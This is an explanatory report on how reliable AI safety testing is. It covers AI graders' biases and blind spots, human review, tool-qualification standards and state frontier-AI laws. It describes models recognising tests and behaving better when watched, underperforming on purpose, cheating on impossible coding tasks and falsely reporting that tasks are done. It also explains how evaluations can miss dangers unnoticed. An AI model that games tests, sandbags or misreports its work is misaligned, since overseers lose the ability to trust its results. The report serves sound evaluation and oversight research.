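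The argument is weaker for language models, because Mahran counts any route from input to output as perception, including copying. A model can distinguish any instructions it can repeat word for word, so by this definition it has no blind spot among them. It may still misjudge a dangerous transcript, but the proof doesn't cover such mistakes. It also doesn't cover scenarios that nobody wrote, since those never reach the model as inputs. The proof supports checking a model against outside information, but it doesn't show that AI auditors must have large blind spots.

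Mahran's other main result is that if the system under test can make every distinction its evaluator makes, it can also behave like a system that makes fewer. Poor performance on a test therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Mahran concludes that anyone who uses behaviour alone to argue that a model can't do something dangerous is assuming that the model cooperated with the test.

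### Systems that recognise a test

A rail or a weld does not react to being inspected, but a language model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in normal use. If *r* is the share of tests it recognises, *u* its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test, and *v* its failure rate when it does, the measured failure rate is

(1 − *r*) × *u* + *r* × *v*

Suppose a model fails in 4% of situations it believes are real and never fails in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 75% of the tests, its measured failure rate is 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 4%. If the next model also has a real failure rate of 4% but recognises 95% of the tests, its measured rate is 0.2%, which looks like a fivefold improvement.

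Some published results may partly reflect this effect. In tests by Kumarage and colleagues, 11 models showed risky behaviour at rates ranging from 14% to 73%, and newer generations did much better. The researchers suggest that newer models may be recognising the tests and adapting to them. The models may also have become safer, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

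For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic's researchers rewrote seeds to make them more realistic and added a model that sends anything implausible back to the auditor to redo. Together, the changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. This figure covers only recognition stated in the model's reasoning, and Anthropic does not know how much the changes affected unstated recognition.

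Most models misbehaved about as often after the changes as before. Their recognition of the tests may not have been suppressing much misbehaviour, since otherwise misbehaviour should have become more common. But the researchers had also made the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models missed them, which would lower the measured rate and could cancel out an increase. A more realistic test can therefore be weaker, and a developer has to check that the model noticed the opportunity before counting its behaviour as safe.

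Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports a more direct experiment. Researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, and its deceptive behaviour increased more sharply than in earlier Claude models. This is better evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour, though suppressing the representation may also affect the model in other ways.

Researchers can also look for models that underperform on purpose. Mahran describes an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2025), who told models to do badly and then added random noise to their internal settings. Noise normally makes a model worse, but these models' scores rose significantly in all 17 pairings of model and benchmark. The noise probably disrupted the deliberate underperformance before it damaged the models' ability. The method may work less well on difficult tasks, where the ability may be as fragile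 as the underperformance.

Dish, an add-on to Petri, makes tests more realistic by using the instructions and software that surround the model in actual use. A developer could also grade a random sample of real conversations the same way it grades the tests. If a model flatters users in 0.2% of tests but 4% of comparable real conversations, the tests are misleading. But as with audits of skipped tests, the sample would have to be enormous to reveal a very rare failure.

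## How reliable are AI models as graders of other AI models?

A model can behave dangerously in a test and still pass if the grader misjudges the transcript. Reading 10,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take a person about 1,670 hours, so developers leave most of the reading to another model.

### From a transcript to a score

A grader is usually an ordinary language model given written instructions on what to look for and what each score means, followed by the transcript. The model replies with a score and often its reasons. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) had models score research proposals from 0 to 100. The top range was for designs that a strong reviewer would not seriously object to, and scores below 10 were for designs that could not answer their own research question.

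Researchers can also calculate a score from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible rating. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked for ratings from one to five and averaged them, weighting each rating by its probability. A model that gives 70% to a four and 30% to a five produces a score of 4.3.

Another method is to show the grader two outputs and ask which is better. The grader's choice depends partly on their order. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. A grader that always picked the first summary would reverse its choice every time, so Llama 2's verdicts mostly reflected position. The researchers therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

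### Agreement with people

People check a grader by labeling some of the same transcripts themselves and counting how often their labels match the grader's. If an AI agent produces 10,000 transcripts and 100 of them are dangerous, a grader that marks every transcript safe will agree with a perfect human reviewer 99% of the time but miss all 100 dangerous ones.

A common correction is *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

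κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement depends on how often each side flags a transcript. For the grader that passes everything, observed and expected agreement are both 99%, so κ is zero. The table compares this grader with two other invented graders.

| Grader | Dangerous transcripts caught | False alarms | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
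| Passes everything | 0 of 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 |
| Cautious | 80 of 100 | 198 | 97.8% | 0.41 |
| Lenient | 50 of 100 | 0 | 99.5% | 0.66 |

The cautious grader has the lowest agreement of the three, although it misses the fewest dangerous transcripts. Kappa gives the useless grader a low score but still ranks the lenient one first, because it counts a false alarm and a missed danger as equally bad. A safety team therefore needs separate figures for the share of dangerous transcripts caught and the number of false alarms.

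Researchers also need to read some of the transcripts that passed. If they read only those with worrying scores, they will find the cautious grader's 198 false alarms but none of its 20 misses.

### Do graders favour their own work?

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between their own summaries and those of other models or people. All three tended to favour their own. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the versions that recognised it better also favoured it more.

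This suggested that models prefer their own work because they recognise it. But the study had no independent judgement of which summary was better, and a grader may choose its own answer for another reason. For example, a model that got a maths problem wrong may choose its own answer over another model's correct one because it is biased towards its own work, or because it can't solve the problem and is guessing.

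In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations. They measured how often a grader chose its own answer when a rival's was better. They then replaced the grader's answer with an equally poor one from a third model, measured how often the grader chose that, and counted only the difference as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed about 90% of the apparent bias.

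Some of the larger models still had a substantial bias. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B favoured its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more than it favoured other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was 23 points. These two results come from only 50 and 58 questions, but both are statistically significant.

The bias did not appear on the news articles from the 2024 study, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to favour their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. However, GPT-5 labelled which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on the accuracy of another AI grader.

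The bias also varies with the task. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), it was lower on criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed instructions. A small Gemma model overrated its own answers to medical questions by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for their own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model it tested on images and text. Models based on Qwen also favoured one another in nine of 12 pairings.

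### Favouring models that make the same mistakes

A developer can avoid self-preference by choosing a different model as the grader, but that may not be enough. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine graders mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The graders marked each answer right or wrong from their own knowledge, without an answer key. The researchers also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each grader. Their similarity metric has the same form as κ and measures how much more often two models give the same answer than would be expected from their accuracies alone.

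Goel and colleagues found that graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because an accurate grader resembles other accurate models. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine graders. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

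A grader without an answer key will tend to accept any wrong answer that it would have given itself, whoever wrote it, so its leniency need not be favouritism. If it mistakes a command that deletes a customer's records for one that only tidies up temporary files, it will pass every agent that uses the command, even if the agent's identity is hidden.

### Finding one planted flaw

*Tampered ML* tests graders on something harder than short answers. Ebadian and colleagues took experiments from 981 published machine-learning papers and had a model write a description of each. A model then made a second version with one deliberate flaw, such as tuning one method more than its rival or letting test data leak into training. The descriptions were typically about 1,050 words long, and the edit changed about 2% of the text. Graders saw both versions and had to choose the sounder design.

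The researchers counted a pair as solved only if the grader chose the original in both orders, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 solved 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs and solved 79.6% of the rest. The older Claude Opus 4.6 solved 43%, so graders are improving quickly.

Models made many of the errors despite noticing the altered passage. When a model chose correctly in one order and chose the flawed design in the other, its reasons for the correct choice identified the planted flaw about 85% of the time. One model objected to a design that left failed runs out of a success rate, then praised the same omission after the researchers swapped the order of the two designs.

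Ebadian and colleagues read the models' reasoning to find out what had misled them. Some models took extra detail as a sign of rigour, or treated a flaw as acceptable because the proposal disclosed it. Others accepted a design because it followed common practice, or repeated the proposal's own justification. A few claimed to remember the original paper and misquoted it. The models could therefore approve a flawed proposal because it was specific, conventional and open about its flaws, qualities that researchers also try to give their work.

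The scores could understate or overstate how well models grade real proposals. The researchers had removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, and human reviewers suggest that only about 86% of the remaining pairs contain a real and consequential flaw, so even an excellent grader might not reach 100%. But a real reviewer seldom has a nearly identical sound version for comparison, which could make the scores too high. When graders scored each proposal separately, Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model tested this way did 4 to 19 points worse than when it saw both versions together.

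### Measurement failures that raise no alarm

A grader can also stop working without anyone noticing. Suppose the evaluation software cuts the end off long transcripts to fit the grader's limit, and an agent deletes a customer's files near the end of a long task. The grader's input doesn't include the deletion, so it passes the transcript. The reported failure rate then falls, which looks like an improvement in the agent.

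Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, formally defines this kind of problem. A measurement is blind to a failure if its reading looks the same as it would for a working system and no other signal reveals the difference.

The best-documented example is a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. At one setting, TRL used the average ratio for a whole passage where the formula needed a separate ratio for each token, or word fragment. According to Bajaj, the training curves looked normal, and a contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with a published specification. Nobody knows how many training runs the bug affected, and Bajaj doesn't measure the harm. A test on three tokens with ratios of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would have caught it, because the faulty code uses 1 for all of them.

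In the three other training examples, Bajaj reinterprets problems that earlier researchers described, such as models learning to exploit the system that scores them. These examples show that the definition fits known problems, but they are not new evidence.

The paper also reports that 19 of 36 public incidents, or 53%, triggered no alarm. This is weak evidence of how common silent failures are. Five of the 19 are failures of evaluation systems, which the paper treats as silent by definition. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second person checked the categories of 20 of them, but not whether they were silent. The incidents also come from court records, regulators and the press, which seldom cover failures that an alarm caught early or that nobody discovered.

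### Many sound results with one shared error

Grading errors matter more when people combine many results into one conclusion. Some AI developers hope to have AI agents do much of the research on keeping more powerful systems safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

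Bowkis and colleagues begin with tasks that have no clear test of success and that people judge unreliably, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, safe model reveals about a larger one. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that nobody would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

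Suppose ten papers each find that a new model is not *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing a hidden goal. If each paper would wrongly clear a scheming model 30% of the time, and their errors were independent, all ten would do so about six times in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every paper clear the model. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 5%, even if no single paper contains a visible error. Two checks with shared misses have the same problem, but with ten papers it is easier to mistake repetition for confirmation.

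The argument shows how such a failure could happen but does not establish how likely it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents produce misleading work, but the developers caught these cases, so the figures are not evidence of errors that escape detection.

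Much research does not depend on a grader's opinion. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, however persuasive the explanation is. Running a program shows whether it gives the right output. A developer could use AI agents mainly for such work. It could also treat ten papers that share an assumption as one piece of evidence. Human researchers share assumptions too, and science has often corrected its errors through further experiments.

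Bowkis and colleagues accept that proofs and code are easier to check and that repeated experiments have corrected errors in fields such as physics, but argue that a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone corrects it. Checking a proof also doesn't show that it proves the right thing. A proof that the braking software meets its specification doesn't show that it works in low sun if the specification leaves out low sun. The two points they accept therefore apply well to individual proofs and programs, but much less well to the final judgement that a system is safe.

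### Do people correct the grader?

Developers often rely on a person to catch the grader's mistakes, but software can make inspectors less careful, as the mammography studies found. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found similar problems when people checked a language model's answers, knowing that the model was usually, but not always, right. Although these participants weren't checking a grader's verdicts, anyone who reviews a generally reliable grader is in much the same position.

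In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5, and could then revise their answer. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time.

According to the published figures, people did worse than the model because they rejected roughly 100 of its 576 correct answers and corrected 72 of its 192 wrong ones. The model was wrong on one question per person. In 20 of the 72 corrected cases, the model had itself switched to the correct answer during the conversation. Tossing a coin would have corrected about 96 of the model's mistakes, but it would also have rejected many more correct answers.

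Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

The second study gave people more time and better resources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They first saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time. The freelancers scored 74%, or 73% if the model also suggested what to look up. After their research, they were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases.

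Another ten people did the research without seeing the model's answers and scored 73% overall. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers in the main study, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Still, the result gives developers another reason to have people record their own judgement before they see the model's.

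Both studies used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes and contradict themselves less, which probably makes their errors harder to catch. Contradictions were one of the main clues that helped people in the first study.

### Remedies that researchers have measured

People could estimate how many dangerous transcripts the cautious grader missed by labeling a random 1,000 of the 9,722 it passed and weighting the results, as in an audit of skipped tests.

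Ebadian and colleagues used similar weighting to check their own test. Reviewers with graduate training examined 210 pairs, chosen to include many that strong models had got wrong, and judged 79% valid. After weighting each group by its share of the full test, the researchers estimated that 86% of all pairs were valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%. The reviewers chose the sounder design before they learned which contained the planted flaw, so the intended answer could not influence their first judgement. However, only one person reviewed each pair.

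Planted flaws show how often a grader misses a known problem, and they also let researchers test better instructions. On 896 of the harder pairs, models did much better when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. These hints are less useful in practice, because nobody knows in advance whether a real proposal is flawed, and a grader told to expect a flaw may report one that isn't there. Giving the grader separate critiques of each design, sorted by severity, also helped, without revealing that either design had a planted flaw.

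Running each comparison in both orders can expose errors without human labels. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in both orders on 43% of the pairs, right in only one on 47%, and wrong in both on about 10%. A developer who sent every inconsistent verdict to a person would review nearly half the pairs and miss only the 10% or so that the model got wrong both times. This method works only for comparisons, because there is no order to reverse when a grader scores one transcript at a time.

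Graders from other developers can show whether a result depends on one company's model. Ebadian and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to decide which of the models' explanations identified the planted flaw, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 recheck 160 of its verdicts. Gemini agreed with 79 of the 80 verdicts that an explanation fully identified the flaw, and GPT-5.2 agreed with 73. Of the 80 verdicts that an explanation did not fully identify it, GPT-5.2 agreed with 76 but Gemini with only 57, so Gemini was the more lenient grader. The comparison shows how much the verdicts depend on the choice of grader, but not how often all three are wrong together. To measure that, people would have to label a random sample of the cases on which the graders agree.

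## What do safety standards and laws require of the tools that choose or judge tests?

Safety standards for cars and aircraft already require manufacturers to plan for a testing tool being wrong. When engineers rely on a tool's output without checking it, these standards can require *tool qualification*, which is evidence that the tool is fit for that use. The rules mostly concern compilers, code checkers and other conventional software, but their definitions are broad enough to cover selectors and graders.

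### Cars

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, sets out how engineers should classify their tools. They first rate the *tool impact*. According to Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, the impact is TI2 if a failure of the tool could put a safety-related fault into the product or leave one undetected, and TI1 otherwise. A tool that can only miss faults therefore gets the same rating as one that can create them.

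Engineers then rate *tool error detection*, their confidence that something will prevent or reveal the tool's mistakes. TD1 means high confidence and TD2 medium. TD3 covers everything else, including cases where nobody knows. The two ratings together give the *tool confidence level*, or TCL:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCL3 tools need the most evidence, although the name suggests that they deserve the most confidence. TCL1 tools need no qualification. The standard also rates each vehicle function by risk, from ASIL A to ASIL D. For TCL3 tools used on ASIL C and D functions, *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) lists two strongly recommended methods: testing the tool against its specification, or developing it under a safety standard. A long record of successful use is less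 strongly recommended as evidence. The tests must use the exact configuration the company uses in production.

A company can often avoid qualification by adding a check. In their paper *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed 37 tools that a company used to develop car software. Eleven initially needed qualification. After the company added some checks, such as having someone inspect a log of the compiler's settings, only one did. They estimate 60 days of work instead of 120, but the 60 days include the analysis of only 25 tools. At the reported average of two days per tool, analysing all 37 would bring the total to 84 days.

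### Aircraft

Aviation regulators in the US and Europe accept DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is safe enough to certify. Its companion document, DO-330, requires a tool to be qualified when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies the tool's output, according to the wording quoted in Lawford's *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*.

DO-178C then sorts these tools by three criteria:

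- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so they could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that could fail to detect an error, and whose output the company uses to justify cutting verification "other than that automated by the tool", or cutting development work that could affect the software.
- Criterion 3 covers tools that could fail to detect an error, where the company makes no such further claim.

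A program that proves code meets its detailed requirements falls under criterion 3 if the company claims nothing more from the proof. If the company also stops testing the individual pieces of code because of the proof, Lawford places the program under criterion 2.

The criterion and the software's safety level determine the *tool qualification level* (TQL), where TQL-1 is the strictest. Software is Level A if its failure could be catastrophic.

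Under criterion 1, the requirement for a tool eases from TQL-1 for level A software to TQL-2 for level B, TQL-3 for level C and TQL-4 for level D. Under criterion 2, a tool needs TQL-4 for levels A and B, the two most critical, and TQL-5 for levels C and D. Under criterion 3, a tool needs only TQL-5 for all four levels.

According to Lawford's slides, TQL-5 has 14 objectives and TQL-4 adds another 24. Six of the TQL-5 objectives concern the user's requirements for the tool and its installation, and the other eight concern dealings with the certifier, quality assurance and keeping track of versions. At TQL-4, the developer must also write requirements for everything the tool does, describe its architecture and verify that the tool meets those requirements.

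*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains why criterion 2 is stricter. DO-178C relies on several layers of verification to catch errors, and a company that uses one tool's output to drop a different check removes a layer. A company that can't meet TQL-4 may still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but it can claim credit only for what the tool checks directly.

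### Industrial equipment

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. It divides tools into three classes, which EL-Sayed (2024) describes in *IEC 61508*, a presentation for the testing company UL Solutions. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the safety software. T2 tools help to test or verify the software and can fail to reveal defects, but can't directly create them. T3 tools, such as compilers, can create defects. By these definitions, tools that choose or judge tests would be T2.

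EL-Sayed criticises the current edition for not matching its demands on T2 and T3 tools to the level of risk. A draft of the next edition does match them, using four levels of evidence. In the version EL-Sayed describes, a tool that can miss errors in the most safety-critical functions needs the lowest level if its mistakes show up directly in its input or output, and the third level if nothing would reveal them. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

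### One selector used in three ways

Neither ISO 26262 nor DO-178C has a category for learned test selectors. The definitions and resulting levels come from the standards, but the classifications below are interpretations that an assessor could dispute. The classifications assume that emergency braking is an ASIL D function and that a comparable aircraft system has level A software.

| How the company uses the selector | ISO 26262 | DO-178C |
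|---|---|---|
| Orders the tests, and all of them finish | TI1, so TCL1: no qualification | No qualification |
| Skips tests, but does a full run before release | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1: no qualification | No qualification |
| Skips tests for good | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3: qualification | Criterion 2, so TQL-4 |

If all thousand braking tests finish before release, a bad order delays the discovery of a fault but can't prevent it. This is a reasonable argument for TI1. It fails if staff stop the tests when the working day begins, as they sometimes did at Westermo, or if some failures appear only when the tests run in a certain order.

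The selector is TI2 because it can miss a fault when it skips 800 tests overnight. A full run on the exact version the company releases would reveal the fault, which supports TD1. That rating depends on the quality of the full run. If engineers routinely dismiss test failures as flaky, TD2 is more accurate, and the selector would need qualification. In the aircraft case, the company claims credit only for the full run, so the selector doesn't reduce the verification the standard requires.

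Without the full run, nothing is likely to reveal a missed fault before release. Auditing a random 2% of skipped tests is hard to describe as providing the medium confidence that TD2 requires, though a company might argue that it does. If only one test can detect the fault, the audit has a one-in-50 chance of running that test after any given change.

The DO-178C classification is less certain. The selector can't insert an error into the aircraft's software, which rules out criterion 1. Criterion 2 applies if the selector automates only the choice of tests, because its output then justifies cutting a different activity, running them. A company could argue that the selector automates regression testing as a whole and so cuts only the process it automates, which would put it under criterion 3 and TQL-5. Criterion 2 fits better, because the selector never runs the software or checks its behavior.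 For level C and D software, both criteria lead to TQL-5.

Both standards require more when a company stops running the full set of tests. Using a trained model or skipping tests at night does not raise the requirements by itself. Facebook's selector would not raise them, because the company ran every test a few hours later.

A grader decides whether a test has passed, so it is also TI2. If nobody reads the transcripts it passes, the rating for dangers it misses would be TD3, even if reviewers catch every false alarm.

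### Why a trained model is hard to qualify

Qualification applies to a fixed version of a tool. EL-Sayed notes that IEC 61508 requires engineers to qualify each new version, and such rules are already hard to meet for conventional software. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches code for errors, warns that every release that changes what the program can do may need requalification under DO-330. Facebook retrained its selector weekly, which would mean 52 versions a year.

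A week also provides too little evidence. At BMW's rate of about 36 failed test sessions a week, even a week without a miss would show only that the selector misses fewer than about 8% of faulty changes. The company could get more cases by replaying older full runs, if it had not trained the model on them. Tan (2026) notes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that statistical guarantees apply only to the configuration engineers measured, and only if new cases resemble the old ones.

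Freezing the model for a year would give engineers a fixed version to qualify, though its predictions might become less accurate as the code changed. Its choices could still vary from week to week, because features such as a test's recent failure rate come from live records. If a logging error caused skipped tests to be recorded as passes, the frozen model would rank those tests lower even though its version number had not changed.

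Engineers also need a specification to test the tool against. They can require a code checker to report every use of a forbidden command, so any missed use is a defect. But if a selector gives a test a 2% chance of failing and the test fails, the selector hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The company could require the selector to find 95% of failing tests, but a selector could meet that target and still skip the brake test every time. Tan describes the general problem that a check can correctly show that a tool meets its formal specification even though the specification omits part of what people need.

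The software around the model is easier to specify. A few lines of ordinary code can add the brake test to every list, whatever its score, and engineers can verify those lines completely. Tan cites an earlier proposal by Bloomfield and Rushby to use a strongly assured guard in this way to compensate for weakly assured components.

DO-330 also allows other methods of meeting its objectives, and Pothon notes that it gives dissimilar tools as an example. A company might therefore propose two dissimilar selectors instead of one qualified selector. But if both learned from the same test history, they would probably miss the same failures.

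### What newer documents say

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, mainly concerns AI that becomes part of the vehicle. According to its scope statement, it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. A carmaker that uses machine learning to select tests therefore has to use ISO 26262 instead.

More specific guidance is coming. Another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, according to the standards body BSI. A draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

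In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety work without such verification, the tool should meet requirements that match the risk. This is close to the existing rule in DO-330. Fully verifying a test selector's decision to skip 800 tests would require running all 800.

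EASA warns that written requirements may not fully describe a trained model's behaviour, and that engineers can't separate that behaviour from the data and training that produced it. The agency published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a further concept paper for consultation in June 2026.

Some AI output is much easier to check than a test selector's. Tan had an AI system write a program that defines the shape of part of an aircraft wing, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks before anyone used it. Later in the project, the calculated stresses looked acceptable, but there wasn't enough evidence that the calculation was precise, so Tan's procedure referred the results to an engineer instead of passing them. A testing team could likewise record "not enough evidence" when a selector has skipped the tests that matter.

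Companies still don't know what evidence an assessor would accept. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) reports that assessment bodies such as TÜV and UL have no formal criteria for accepting certification evidence generated by a machine-learning system.

### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The laws focus on what a developer discloses and whether it follows its own procedures, and much less on its testing tools.

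California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use third parties in those assessments. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

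Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

California's law does not specify who may choose or grade the tests, and it does not stop a developer from using one of its models to evaluate the next. New York's requirements to publish a framework and report incidents do not settle these questions either. Illinois comes closest by requiring an outsider to audit the developer every year. But if auditors check only whether a developer followed its framework, they could approve a developer whose framework lets its own model grade every transcript. The audits would be a much better safeguard if auditors also measured how many dangerous transcripts the grader marks as safe.

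### Should the law restrict who grades?

A law could forbid developers from using their own models to grade new ones. Developers choose the scenarios, the grader and its instructions, and they profit if the new model passes. Goel and colleagues also found that graders gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, and a developer's successive models are likely to be similar. Carmakers can't rely on an unchecked tool just because they built it, and there seems to be little reason to give AI developers more freedom when the possible harm is greater.

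But the ban would have serious drawbacks. A developer's newest model may be the best grader available. In the experiment with flawed research designs, Claude Opus 5 did far better than the older Claude Opus 4.6. A developer might have to switch to a weaker grader, or send confidential transcripts about weapons or hacking to a competitor. The competitor's model might also make many of the same mistakes, since accurate models from different companies tend to share errors. If the law required people to do all the grading, developers would probably run far fewer tests.

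Requiring a certified version of each grader would create the same problem as weekly retraining. If certification took a year, developers would have to use year-old graders on new models.

A rule that requires evidence would be better than a ban. As under ISO 26262, the developer could use any grader, but it could not count a pass as evidence of safety until an independent evaluator had measured how often the grader misses dangerous behaviour. The evaluator could plant 300 transcripts with known dangerous behaviour, keep them secret from the developer, and check how many the grader passes. If the grader passes none, its miss rate on dangers of that kind is probably below 1%.

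The evaluator should also read a random sample of real transcripts that the grader passed. Reading 300 would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. This would expose a badly broken grader, but even if none of the 300 were dangerous, 10,000 passed transcripts could still include nearly 100 dangerous ones.
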